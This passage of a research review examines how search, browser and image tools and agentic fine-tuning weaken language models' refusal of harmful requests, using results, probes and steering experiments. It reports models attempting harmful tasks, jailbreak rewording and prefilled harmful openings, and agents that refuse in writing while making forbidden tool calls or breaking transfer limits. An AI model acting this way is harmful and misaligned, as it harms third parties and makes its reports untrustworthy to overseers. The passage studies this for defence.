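|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3B, RRB | 29.8% | 39.8% | 51.4% | +10.0 | +11.6 |
| Qwen-3B, StrongREJECT | 31.3% | 52.7% | 63.5% | +21.4 | +10.8 |
| Qwen-3B, WildTeaming | 87.0% | 87.5% | 88.6% | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen-7B, RRB | 16.2% | 29.1% | 32.4% | +12.9 | +3.3 |
| Qwen-7B, StrongREJECT | 14.3% | 27.3% | 36.3% | +13.0 | +9.0 |
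| Qwen-7B, WildTeaming | 81.7% | 83.9% | 87.3% | +2.2 | +3.4 |

Zhan and colleagues say that harmful rates reach twice the plain model's with search and three times after training. For these two models, the largest ratios are 1.9 with search and 2.5 after training, both for Qwen-7B on StrongREJECT. Comparing only the trained agent with the plain model would show a 22-point increase on that test, but 13 of those points came from adding the search tool and 9 from training.

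Tool access had the larger effect in three of the four comparisons on RRB and StrongREJECT. On WildTeaming, neither effect could be large, because the plain models already gave harmful answers to more than 80% of the prompts.

The measured effect of tool access also includes the effect of different instructions, because the agent's prompt explains how to search and the plain model's doesn't. Both prompts describe an assistant that supports "ANY user instruction", which may raise all the rates of harmful behavior. The effect of training is easier to isolate, because the prompt, search engine and search limit stay the same.

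*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same three safety tests with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It also reports that both the untrained agent and an agent trained by Jin and colleagues' method were much less safe than the plain model.

### How firm the training effect is

The measured effect of training depends on the judge. Zhan and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-OSS-20B, against human labels on 192 answers, and it matched 89% of the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 94%. When they judged the 7B agents again with Claude, training raised the harmful rate slightly, by 2.5 points on RRB, 5.2 on StrongREJECT and 0.3 on WildTeaming, compared with 3.3, 9.0 and 3.4 with GPT-OSS-20B.

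The learning algorithm affects whether search training makes an agent more or less harmful. Zhan and colleagues also trained the 7B agent for correct answers with GRPO, and its harmful rates fell below those of the untrained agent: from 29.1% to 23.0% on RRB, from 27.3% to 20.0% on StrongREJECT and from 83.9% to 78.8% on WildTeaming. It answered factual questions at least about as well as the PPO agent, so getting better at search doesn't have to make an agent more harmful.

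It is unclear why GRPO helped. Zhan and colleagues found it less stable than PPO, so they gave it a drift penalty five times as large (β = 0.05 instead of 0.01) and added a term to stop the probabilities of certain words from falling. The larger penalty might explain why the agent changed less, but not why it became safer than before training. The GRPO agent's safe answers were also less helpful than the untrained agent's, which could reflect either more outright refusals or shorter answers. Yang and colleagues found GRPO worse than PPO, but they measured the safety of queries after a cue, while Zhan and colleagues measured the safety of answers without one. The two findings could therefore both be right.

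Where training raised the harmful rate, this may be partly because agents searched more. After PPO training, the 7B agent searched on 63% to 73% of the harmful prompts, more often than before, and a larger share of its outputs involved unsafe queries. On RRB and StrongREJECT, agents gave the fewest harmful answers when they didn't search and the most when at least one query was unsafe. This is only a correlation, since a request the model is inclined to obey may lead to both an unsafe query and a harmful answer. Blocking unsafe searches lowered the trained 7B agent's harmful rate on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 31.1%, so unsafe queries probably explain a minority of the harmful answers.

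The agent also became less cautious in general. The untrained 7B agent refused 5.4% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, while the agent trained with PPO refused 1.0%. That may be an improvement in itself, but it resembles a result from the chat experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which teaching models to answer harmless requests they had tended to refuse also made them more compliant with harmful ones.

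The three-way comparison leaves out the trained model without its search tool. If that model also gave more harmful answers than the plain one, the training would have weakened refusal itself. Otherwise, the increase in harmful answers would depend on the model being able to search.

### Why rewarding correct answers could do this

Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to a conflict between two stages of training. Chat training taught the models to refuse harmful requests or divert them to safer subjects. Search training rewards queries that find the answer, and the best query for an ordinary question is often one that closely matches it. A model that carries this habit over to a harmful request will search for exactly what the user asked for.

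Some of their evidence fits this explanation. The researchers saved copies of the models during 200 steps of training and found that accuracy on factual questions rose as query safety under the cue fell. According to the ICML abstract, the decline appeared within as few as 50 steps. The models' internal activations also shifted towards a pattern associated with harmful queries. But anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. A more direct test would be to train a model on questions that can't be answered by copying them into the search box, and check whether its queries remain safer.

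With the cue, the first query also became closer in meaning to the harmful request. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.86 in Qwen and from 0.79 to 0.91 in Llama. This is again an effect of the cue on trained models, so it shows how the queries became harmful but not that training caused the change.

Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to weaken safety in every subject. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning, without search, on math or code problems with checkable answers. On five sets of harmful prompts, the models stayed as safe as before or became safer.

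Cho and colleagues also give a mathematical account of when this should happen. Let *z* be one way of responding to a prompt *x*, and *g<sub>x</sub>*(*z*) its chance of earning the reward. The ideal result of training with a drift penalty is then

$$p^{*}(z\mid x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x)\,e^{g_x(z)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model's probability of responding that way and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a model is equally likely to search for a question as it stands or for a safer related topic, and that these succeed 60% and 20% of the time. With β = 0.2, their weights are *e*³ ≈ 20.1 and *e*¹ ≈ 2.7, so the model ends up searching for the question as it stands 88% of the time.

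Writing *s<sub>x</sub>*(*z*) for the safety of a response and *w<sub>x</sub>*(*z*) for the weight *e*<sup>*g*/β</sup>, Cho and colleagues show that

$$\text{change in safety}\ \le\ \frac{\big|\mathrm{Cov}(s_x,w_x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}[w_x]}$$

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting model's responses. If success has nothing to do with safety, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. That is plausible for arithmetic, where a correct solution is no more dangerous than a wrong one.

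The formula, taken literally, also predicts no loss of safety from search training. Responses to harmful requests never earn a reward in training, so they all have the same weight and the ideal model responds to these requests as it did before. But the formula handles each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns on one kind can spread to another. Yang and colleagues' explanation depends on this kind of spread. Copying a request into a search box works the same way whether or not the request is harmful, so the habit could spread easily, whereas less of what a model learns from careful arithmetic would carry over to a harmful request.

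## Tool access without further training

Giving a model tools can make it more likely to carry out harmful requests, even if its weights do not change. When Zhan and colleagues gave a Qwen model a search tool before any further training, its rate of harmful responses often rose more than it did during the training that followed. Other researchers have found the same effect in browser agents, agents that retrieve information and models that examine images. The increases range from about 2 percentage points to more than 60, and the largest come from studies that also changed the model's instructions and environment. Comparing a chat model with a tuned agent therefore measures the combined effect of tool access and training.

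### Browser agents

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, compared eight models as chatbots and as agents that operate a web browser. They wrote or adapted 100 harmful tasks, each with a chat version and a browser version. In one chat task, the user asks for an email that would persuade someone to share their social security number. In the browser version, the user asks the agent to write that email to a particular address. Most browser tasks took place on imitation websites. A judge, usually GPT-4o, counted any attempt at the harm, even a failed one, so the results measure willingness rather than ability.

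GPT-4o attempted 12 of the 100 tasks as a chatbot and 74 as a browser agent. The agent built on GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67, but those built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11 and 10.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 98 out of 100 for GPT-4o, which later papers have repeated. It includes 24 tasks that the agent attempted only after people reworded them to get around its initial refusals. Kumar and colleagues report no chat results for the reworded requests, so this figure combines the effects of the browser and the rewording. The like-for-like comparison, using the original requests, is between 12 tasks in chat and 74 in the browser.

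The researchers also tested possible causes of the weaker refusal. Putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests raised compliance only in Gemini 1.5, so a long input was not generally enough to weaken refusal. In the revised version of the paper, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), they gave the models the browser versions of the tasks and imitation tools, such as one for sending email. The models refused about as often as in chat, so neither the browser wording nor a list of available tools was enough to weaken refusal.

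The cause must therefore be something else that the agent software adds, or a combination of factors. OpenHands, the software that ran the agents, supplied its own instructions, showed the model the current page and kept a history of its actions. It also gave the model up to ten steps, and so more chances to comply than the chatbot, which replied once. An agent with a 10% chance of complying at each step, independently of the others, would comply at least once in ten steps 65% of the time. Real steps are not independent, but some agents did refuse and then carry on. One built on o1-mini wrote that it couldn't help create a TikTok account with false details, then went on to fill in a false name. Kumar and colleagues did not test these additions one at a time, so GPT-4o's 62-point increase is the effect of the whole agent setup.

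AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful agent tasks by Andriushchenko and colleagues, appeared in the same month. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Mistral Large 2 had a harm score of 82.2% on it when users asked directly, without any attack. An agent can evidently be very compliant, but the same model might comply nearly as often in chat. Isolating the effect of tool access would require results for the same requests without tools.

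The survey describes two other studies with such a baseline. Chiang and colleagues (2025) found that a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the model on its own refused all of them. Saha and colleagues (2025) found that putting a model inside a coding agent multiplied the success rate of attacks on it by 1.6 on average.

### Agents that look things up

Even a simple search agent refuses less often than the model it runs on. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five models without tools, with access to Wikipedia, and with two programs for searching the open web. The table shows how often the models refused harmful tasks from the SafeArena benchmark. The last column is for "uncensored" versions, whose weights other developers had edited to remove the tendency to refuse.

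| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) | Uncensored, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 72% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 61% | 58% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 57% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 47% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 63% | – |

The average refusal rate fell from 84% without search to between 60% and 63% with it. The margins of error on the agents' rates are 7 to 12 points, so chance could explain the smallest differences but not the overall pattern. According to the paper's abstract, agents with search often behave less safely than uncensored models. Some agents refused less than uncensored models on tests of social bias, but on the harmful tasks the uncensored version of each model refused least.

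Yu and colleagues then varied what an agent built on Llama-3.2 retrieved. A single document caused most of the drop in refusal. Retrieving ten documents in each of four search rounds lowered refusal only slightly more, and more accurate searches did not lower it further. They conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its amount or accuracy.

But even the single-document agent had instructions to search and answer, which the plain model lacked. Yu and colleagues suggest that such instructions may compete with safety. When they added reminders to consider ethics and safety, this restored, on average, about half of the refusals that the agents in the table had lost.

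*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) separates the act of searching from the text the search returns. The share of harmful outputs was 28.7% without retrieval and 47.1% for an agent that fetched a web page after receiving a harmful request. In another condition, the model fetched the same page in response to a harmless message and received the harmful request in the next message. Its outputs were less harmful than the agent's but more harmful than without retrieval.

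The page itself therefore seems to cause part of the increase in harmful compliance. The rest occurs because a model that has already searched in response to a harmful request is less likely to refuse it, which the paper calls a commitment bias. This bias may also help explain why Yang and colleagues' cue, which made models search before they could refuse, was so effective.

### Tools for examining images

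*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, using 11 models that accept images. Each request pairs a picture with a question, such as a picture of a pickpocket with "How can I do this?" The models received about 7,900 such requests from three benchmarks, once with tools and once without. The tools only examine the picture, by labelling its contents, zooming in, reading text or running code on it, so only the model's written answer can be harmful.

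Every model refused harmful tasks less often with tools than without them, on every benchmark. The average rate of failing to refuse rose 5.7 points, from 32.3% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 20.8% to 25.5% and GPT-5.4 from 14.6% to 16.8%. GLM-5V-Turbo had the largest increase, from 38.7% to 51.3%.

These increases are much smaller than GPT-4o's in the browser. The models are newer, but the two conditions also differed less, since the questions were identical and the instructions similar. Takehi and colleagues also varied the instructions for five of the models. Tools raised failures by 3.8 points with a very short prompt and by 4.2 points with a longer one that set out a procedure, so the longer prompt is not the main cause of the increase. However, both prompts for the tool condition told the model to use tools, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having tools from the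 effect of being told to use them.

Tools also made some answers safer. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 264 requests only when it had no tools and 124 only when it had them. These paired counts, from the appendix, don't always match the main results. For Qwen3-VL on VLSBench, they imply an increase of 4.5 points, while the main results give 16. They imply an average increase of about 5 points across all models and benchmarks, so the overall finding holds whichever figures are right.

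Takehi and colleagues' main explanation is "context dilution", in which the harmful request becomes a smaller and more distant part of what the model is reading as tool results accumulate. To test this, they counted the tool calls each model made on requests it had refused without tools. Failures were close to zero when the model made no calls and rose steadily with one, two, and three or more calls.

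This fits the explanation, but the models chose how many calls to make, so the extra calls could be a result of their willingness to help rather than its cause. A model that recognises a harmful request at once has little reason to zoom in on the picture, while one that is going to help may make several calls.

Repeating the request is a stronger test, because the researchers controlled it. They discarded the model's final answer, showed it the original picture and question again without mentioning safety, and asked for a new answer. Failures fell by 7.6% on average. If this is a relative reduction, which would fit the paper's description of a partial remedy, it is about 3 percentage points, half of the increase that came with tools. But the researchers also switched off the tools for the new answer and gave the model a second chance to refuse, and either change could also explain the drop.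 They could have checked this by asking for a new answer without tools and without repeating the request.

In another test, the only tool was zoom. The average failure rate was 34.0% with the real tool and 34.2% with a fake version that returned the original picture. The tool's output therefore mattered little, and the act of calling the tool may matter more.

The fake zoom result, however, only partly fits context dilution. Each call showed the model the harmful picture again, which didn't help, but repeating the picture and the question together did. Either the model needed a reminder of the question, or the improvement came from switching off the tools. The result also doesn't contradict *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, since a web page can supply harmful information the model lacked, whereas a zoomed picture contains nothing new.

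The researchers also suggest that tools shift the model's attention from safety to describing what it has found. Among requests that a model refused both with and without tools, 52% of the refusals with tools opened with a description of the picture, compared with about 19% without. Because all of these answers were refusals, this change in style is only indirect evidence about why the model failed to refuse other requests.

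### Refusing in words while acting

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, refuse in writing but attempt a harmful tool call anyway. Each model played a workplace assistant with access to sensitive data, such as patient records from a drug trial. The harmful scenarios ranged from plain requests for restricted data to invented emergencies and false claims of authority. The study included 17,420 runs, 3,887 of them harmless controls. One program checked whether the model had attempted a forbidden tool call, and another searched its final message for a refusal.

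In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it also called the tools to look up clinical data and export a document. Such cases persisted even when the system prompt included instructions to check that each call was authorised and to explain any refusal. With these instructions, all six models sometimes refused in writing but also made a forbidden call. This happened in 219 runs, or about 5% of the harmful ones.

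Separate scores for text and actions hide this overlap. Suppose that a model refuses in writing in a share *r* of runs and attempts a forbidden call in a share *h*. The share *g* in which it does both can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\ r+h-1)\ \le\ g\ \le\ \min(r,\ h)$$

If both scores are 50%, the overlap could range from zero, where every refusal is genuine, to 50%, where every refusal comes with the forbidden act. Cartagena and Teixeira give the example of a refusal rate of 60% and a harm rate of 80%. If both are shares of the same runs, the overlap must be at least 40%, though they say it might be close to zero.

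When the system prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, it refused in writing in about 35% of harmful runs and attempted a forbidden call in 84%. Based on those two rates alone, it could have attempted a forbidden call in anywhere from about half to all of the runs where it refused. The actual share was 79% (211 of 266), compared with only 7% for Claude.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. The program scored the final message, which comes after all the tool calls. A model might therefore have looked up the data, then identified the request as improper and declined to reveal it. Such a refusal may have been genuine, even though the model had already made the forbidden lookup.

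Claude was the safest model overall, attempting a forbidden call in 20% of harmful runs under neutral instructions, compared with 67% to 79% for the others. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute this mainly to Claude avoiding tools, because it made no calls in 74% of these runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models were similarly unsafe. But making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, so excluding those runs removes many of Claude's successful refusals.

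*Mind the GAP* has no condition without tools, so it can't show whether the models would have refused more often in chat. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) included one in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, but it doesn't work as a baseline. They had Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B handle transfers at a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums. The requests sounded like ordinary business, such as moving $2,000 as an internal correction. With tools, Llama broke or tried to break the rules in 12% to 85% of cases and Mistral in 0% to 76%, depending on the kind of request.

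The abstract reports perfect compliance with the rules without tools. However, a model without tools can't exceed a transfer limit, so the researchers could check only its text. Even without tools, Mistral's text broke the rules in up to 18% of cases. The study shows that both models often ignored an explicit rule when they could act, but it doesn't show how much of this was due to the tools.

The three researchers also report that, on one kind of request, Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs but completed them in only 41%, and they infer that safeguards can hide many unsafe attempts. This gap may come from how they counted. The 100 runs seem to combine 50 in which the software blocked forbidden transfers with 50 in which it allowed them. If so, violations could succeed in only half of the runs, which could explain why 41% is exactly half of 82%.

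### The models had already learned to use tools

These studies can't show what agentic training does to refusal, because the models had generally received it before the tests. Developers now commonly teach chat models to use tools before releasing them. For example, Moonshot presents Kimi K2.5 as a model for "visual agentic intelligence", and Alibaba describes Qwen3.5 as a step toward "native multimodal agents". Kumar and colleagues also infer from the refusals with imitation tools that developers had given the models safety training for tool calls. Any effects of either kind of training are present in the model whether or not it has tools during a test.

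Suppose that, before agentic training, a model complies with 5% of harmful requests in chat and 25% with tools. After training, it complies with 10% in chat and 45% with tools. Testing only the finished model would show that tool access raises compliance by 35 points. Researchers would also have to test the model before training to learn that the effect was only 20 points then, and that training raised compliance with tools by 20 points. If training had instead lowered compliance with tools from 60% to 45%, the test of the finished model would have given the same result.

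Of the 11 models Takehi and colleagues tested, AdaReasoner, a small model that its developers tuned to use image tools, had the highest failure rate both without tools (66.3%) and with them (71.2%). The tuning may have weakened its refusals, but they didn't test the model as it was before tuning.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 33.1% of requests in its ordinary version and 48.2% in a version called Agentic Vision. Takehi and colleagues present this as further evidence that tools weaken refusal, but they also describe Agentic Vision as tuned for agentic use. If its weights differ from those of the ordinary version, the 15-point increase combines the effects of tools and training.

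To find out whether agentic training increases the effect of tool access, researchers would have to test a model with and without tools, both before and after that training. Outside researchers can't do this for most commercial models because they can't access a version from before the training.

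## The first explanation: refusal is lost in training

Access to tools can't fully explain why agents refuse less. Hahm and colleagues used the same tools and prompts before and after training, and refusals still fell in several models. The lost-refusal explanation blames the training itself:

1. A chat model's refusal depends largely on the first few words of its response.
2. Agentic training data teaches the model to open its response with an action.
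3. Nothing in the training objective protects refusal.
4. Therefore, agentic training weakens refusal.

Each premise is at least partly right, but together they show only that refusal can weaken, not that it must.

### Three meanings of "lost"

| Meaning | State of the model after training | What tests should find |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | It can no longer distinguish harmful requests, or can no longer refuse them | Probes find no sign of harm, or no cue or steering brings back sensible refusals. Refusal is gone in plain chat too |
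| Weakened | It can still refuse, but needs a stronger reason | Refusals fall in every setting, including plain chat. A modest push restores them |
| Present but not triggered | Its tendency to refuse is intact, but the agent's prompts or habits no longer set it off | Refusal in plain chat is unchanged, and returns elsewhere under the right conditions |

A model's refusal rate can fall without any further training. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from *AgentHarm*. The model refused 94% of them in conversation, 55% when its prompt also listed tools, and 10% when it was told to act with the tools. Its weights were the same throughout, so a low refusal rate in an agent test does not by itself show that training erased refusal.

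### Refusal and the first few words

The first premise comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

The researchers then forced the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, to begin their replies with a refusal. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the harmful rate from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. People who write such words rarely go on to comply, and models learn this pattern from ordinary text during pretraining. Safety training can therefore prevent many harmful replies just by making a refusal the most likely opening.

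The reverse also works. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model went on to give a harmful response in 42.1% of cases, compared with almost none otherwise. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

where *h*<sub>1</sub> is the first token and *h*<sub>>1</sub> is the rest. Suppose that the harmful opening has a probability of 0.1% and the rest, once the model has begun, 80%. The whole answer then has a probability of only 0.08%, but if something else supplies the opening, this jumps to 80%.

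Qi and colleagues also explain why refusal training tends to change only the opening of a response. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it isn't penalized for how it would have continued from one.

Later work qualifies the premise by suggesting that the exact refusal phrase doesn't matter much. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), safety training on answers that gave reasons for declining but left out the refusal itself did not consistently increase harmful compliance. But those answers still began with the reasons, so the opening may matter.

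The depth of refusal also depends on how developers train it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. This cut the rate of harmful responses after five supplied tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%. A staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100 of a response.

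*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations differ more clearly between harmful and harmless content as a response goes on, though mainly at special tokens that researchers insert into the text. When a model continues a harmful answer instead of stopping, its activations may therefore still mark the answer as harmful.

### Opening with an action

Hahm and colleagues found the same dependence on stock openings in Llama-3.1-8B before agentic training. All of its refusals of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals of risky code tasks began with "I can't". After training, its most likely first words in response to harmful web tasks were ones that begin an action. A typical reply from the web agent names a page element and then gives a command to click it, which leaves no obvious place for a refusal.

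However, a habit learned on harmless tasks does not always carry over to harmful ones. GPT-4o-mini's refusals barely fell after training, and Qwen's rose slightly on web tasks, although it also completed more of the harmful tasks.

The premise fits reinforcement learning for search less well. Yang and colleagues rewarded their models for following a fixed format of reasoning, then searches, then an answer. A wrong answer in the right format still earned 0.2 or 0.3 points out of 1, compared with 0.1 in the wrong format. Yet in one of their examples, the trained Qwen model responded to a harmful request by abandoning the format and opening with "I cannot". Ordinary refusal scores also changed little.

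### How harmless data can damage refusal

Neither imitation nor reinforcement learning rewards a model for keeping its refusals. Qi and colleagues saw the effects quickly when they trained the Llama-2 chat model to summarise dialogues and, separately, to turn questions into database queries. The chat model was very likely to begin its answers with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the training examples began directly with the summary or the query. The largest updates therefore affected the model's predictions of the first few tokens, which refusals also depend on.

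After ten training steps, the harmful rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% with the summaries and to 13.6% with the database queries. After more than 600 steps, the rates were 25.5% and 14.9%, so almost nine-tenths of the increase came in the first ten steps. The database queries resemble agentic data more closely, because each answer is a piece of code with no introduction.

To check whether changes to the opening caused the damage, the researchers limited how far training could shift each token's probability. They multiplied the usual update for token *t* by a weight:

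$$w_t=2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token in the training example, π<sub>aligned</sub> is the original chat model, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely than it originally was. A larger β<sub>t</sub> makes the weight shrink sooner.

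With a strong limit on changes to the first five tokens and a weak one on changes to the rest, the harmful rate ended at 3.2% on both datasets, compared with 23.4% and 15.4% after ordinary training. The models learned their tasks nearly as well. A weak limit on every token did not prevent the loss of refusal. In Llama-2, changes to the first few tokens seem to have caused most of that loss.

Gemma is a counterexample. Its harmful rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% and 2.8% after ordinary training on the same two datasets, even though that training did nothing to protect its refusals either. The researchers trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, which may explain the difference. A training objective that doesn't protect refusal can weaken it, but the damage also depends on the model and on how aggressive the training is. Repeating the limited training with agent demonstrations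 would test whether the same mechanism operates in agent training.

### Forcing the agent to refuse

If training had erased refusal, an agent should have trouble refusing even with help. Hahm and colleagues forced their tuned Llama agents to begin each response with "I can't".

| Llama agent | No forced opening | "I can't" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful web tasks refused | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful web tasks completed | 76.2% | 0% |
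| Harmless web tasks completed | 22.4% | 10.3% |
| Risky code tasks refused | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| Risky code tasks completed | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Harmless household tasks completed by the code agent | 84.3% | 46.8% |

The web agent could evidently still decline a task and leave it undone. The 100% refusal rate may be partly automatic, because the WebDojo benchmark detects refusals by phrases such as "I can't", but that does not explain why the number of completed harmful tasks fell to zero.

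This is weak evidence that the agent still had its safety training, though. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the base models also became mostly safe when forced to begin with a refusal, even though they had no safety training. Nor does a forced refusal necessarily show that the agent can tell harmful tasks from harmless ones. It also made the web agent lose more than half of its successes on harmless tasks.

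The code agent, by contrast, still completed almost half of the risky tasks after writing "I can't", so its opening words no longer determined what it did next. This is a problem for the first premise, at least for agents that can write a refusal and then run code anyway.

PING, Hahm and colleagues' remedy, is a better test because it leaves the decision to the agent. It opens the agent's response with a sentence about helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones. With this opening, the Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks, and success on harmless tasks fell by at most 5 points across the open models. The agents could therefore still distinguish the two kinds of task when reminded to. When a similar sentence was put at the end of the user's request instead, the refusal rate was only 14.3%, which again suggests that the start of the response is especially important.

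### Signs of harm in the activations

Hahm and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions, using activations averaged over each instruction. A positive reading means the probe classifies the text as harmful, and zero favors neither class. They then applied the probes to the tuned agents on WebDojo's 70 harmful tasks.

| Tuned agent | Average over the input | Final token before the response | Final token with PING |
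|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.14 | −4.87 | 2.29 |
| GLM-4-9B | 3.93 | −6.88 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.45 | −8.18 | 3.91 |

On the usual scale for such probes, a reading of 6.14 corresponds to a 99.8% probability that the text is harmful, and −4.87 to less than 1%. The agents' activations therefore contained signs of harm while the agents processed the task, but not when they began to respond. This pattern would be expected if refusal were present but not triggered, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that training erased the model's recognition of harm.

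But a model can recognise harm without being disposed to refuse. The probes gave high readings to phrases such as "hacking tools", which even a model with no safety training might represent differently from "bananas". *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work showing that models can encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The probes therefore show that the agents could still recognise harm, but not how much of their tendency to refuse survived training.

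The readings have technical limits too. The researchers trained the probes on averages but applied them to single tokens. They also describe the training data inconsistently, as chat instructions in one place and as including WebDojo's own tasks in another. In one example, the final-token reading was lower after agentic training, but showing that training generally lowers the reading would require average readings from the original models.

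The next test was activation steering. At each step, the researchers added the probe's direction **v** to the activations **a** at the last token:

$$\mathbf{a}\leftarrow\mathbf{a}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The number α sets the steering strength. According to the main text, steering raised the Llama agent's refusal of harmful web tasks from 0% to 95.9%, but the appendix gives a starting rate of 6.1%. The appendix also reports the effect on harmless tasks.

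| Tuned web agent | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% → 95.9% | 0% → 98.0% | 73.5% → 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 4.1% → 93.9% | 0% → 55.1% | 69.4% → 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2% → 44.9% | 0% → 0% | 75.5% → 63.3% |

Steering is better evidence against erasure than the forced opening, because the model words the refusal itself. Llama's refusal of harmless tasks under steering can also support the view that refusal survived training. The direction came from comparing harmful and harmless instructions, so adding it may make the model treat any task as harmful. A model that still tended to refuse harmful tasks would then refuse everything. Alternatively, the direction may make refusal phrases more likely whatever the task.

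At a lower strength, the Llama agent refused 16.3% of harmful tasks, a small improvement on 6.1%, and no harmless ones. Qwen provides the clearest evidence that an agent can still refuse selectively, since it refused nearly half of the harmful tasks and none of the harmless ones. However, agentic training had not reduced Qwen's refusals on the web in the first place.

The refusal signal can also weaken without agentic fine-tuning. *Behavior Beyond Text* reports that giving tools to chat models, without training them further, weakened the signal along a refusal direction in four of five models. In most of them, restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only a minority of unsafe tool calls, and it usually did so by making the model stop calling tools at all. In two models, removing the direction increased refusal, so a single direction can be a poor measure of the tendency to refuse.

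### A separate direction for harmful searches

Yang and colleagues looked for a direction that controls how harmful a search query is. They recorded the original chat models' activations at the marker that opens the first query and compared the averages for two sets of cases:

$$\mathbf{d}=\frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{-}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_{+}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{-}\rVert}$$

For Qwen, both sets contained harmful requests, but only one included the cue that makes the model search before it can refuse. Without the cue, Qwen typically refused first and then searched for something safer. Llama rarely searched without the cue, so for Llama the researchers compared harmful requests with harmless ones and included the cue in both sets.

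They used steering to check that these directions affect behaviour. Qwen's query-safety score rose from 36.1 to 64.5 out of 100, often because the model added words such as "legal consequences of" to its query. Llama's rose from 27.6 to 54.5.

The researchers then followed both models through 200 steps of GRPO training for search. With the cue, the activations at the first query moved about 2.5 times as far towards the harmful end of the direction as in the original models. Because the direction came from the original models, training seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

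Qwen's direction is nearly at right angles to its refusal direction, **r**. Moving the activations a distance α along **d** changes their position along **r** by

$$\alpha\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r})\approx 0$$

Training could therefore make Qwen's queries more harmful without weakening its refusal signal, which fits its nearly unchanged refusal scores. On this evidence, search training changed what Qwen searches for more than whether it refuses, so lost refusal is a less likely explanation for the harmful queries.

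The result is less certain for Llama, whose direction was built by comparing harmful and harmless requests. A Qwen direction built the same way had a cosine of 0.55 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 57 degrees, so moving along such a direction could affect refusal too. Right angles are also common between unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they are not strong evidence that two properties are separate.

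The 2.5-fold shift is a ratio, so it could be small in absolute terms if the original value was small. In Qwen, steering worked well at layer 14 and much less well at layer 18, but the researchers measured the shift at layer 28. The shift may therefore accompany the harmful queries without causing them. Tracking the refusal direction through the same 200 steps would show more directly whether training weakened refusal.

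### The missing test in plain chat

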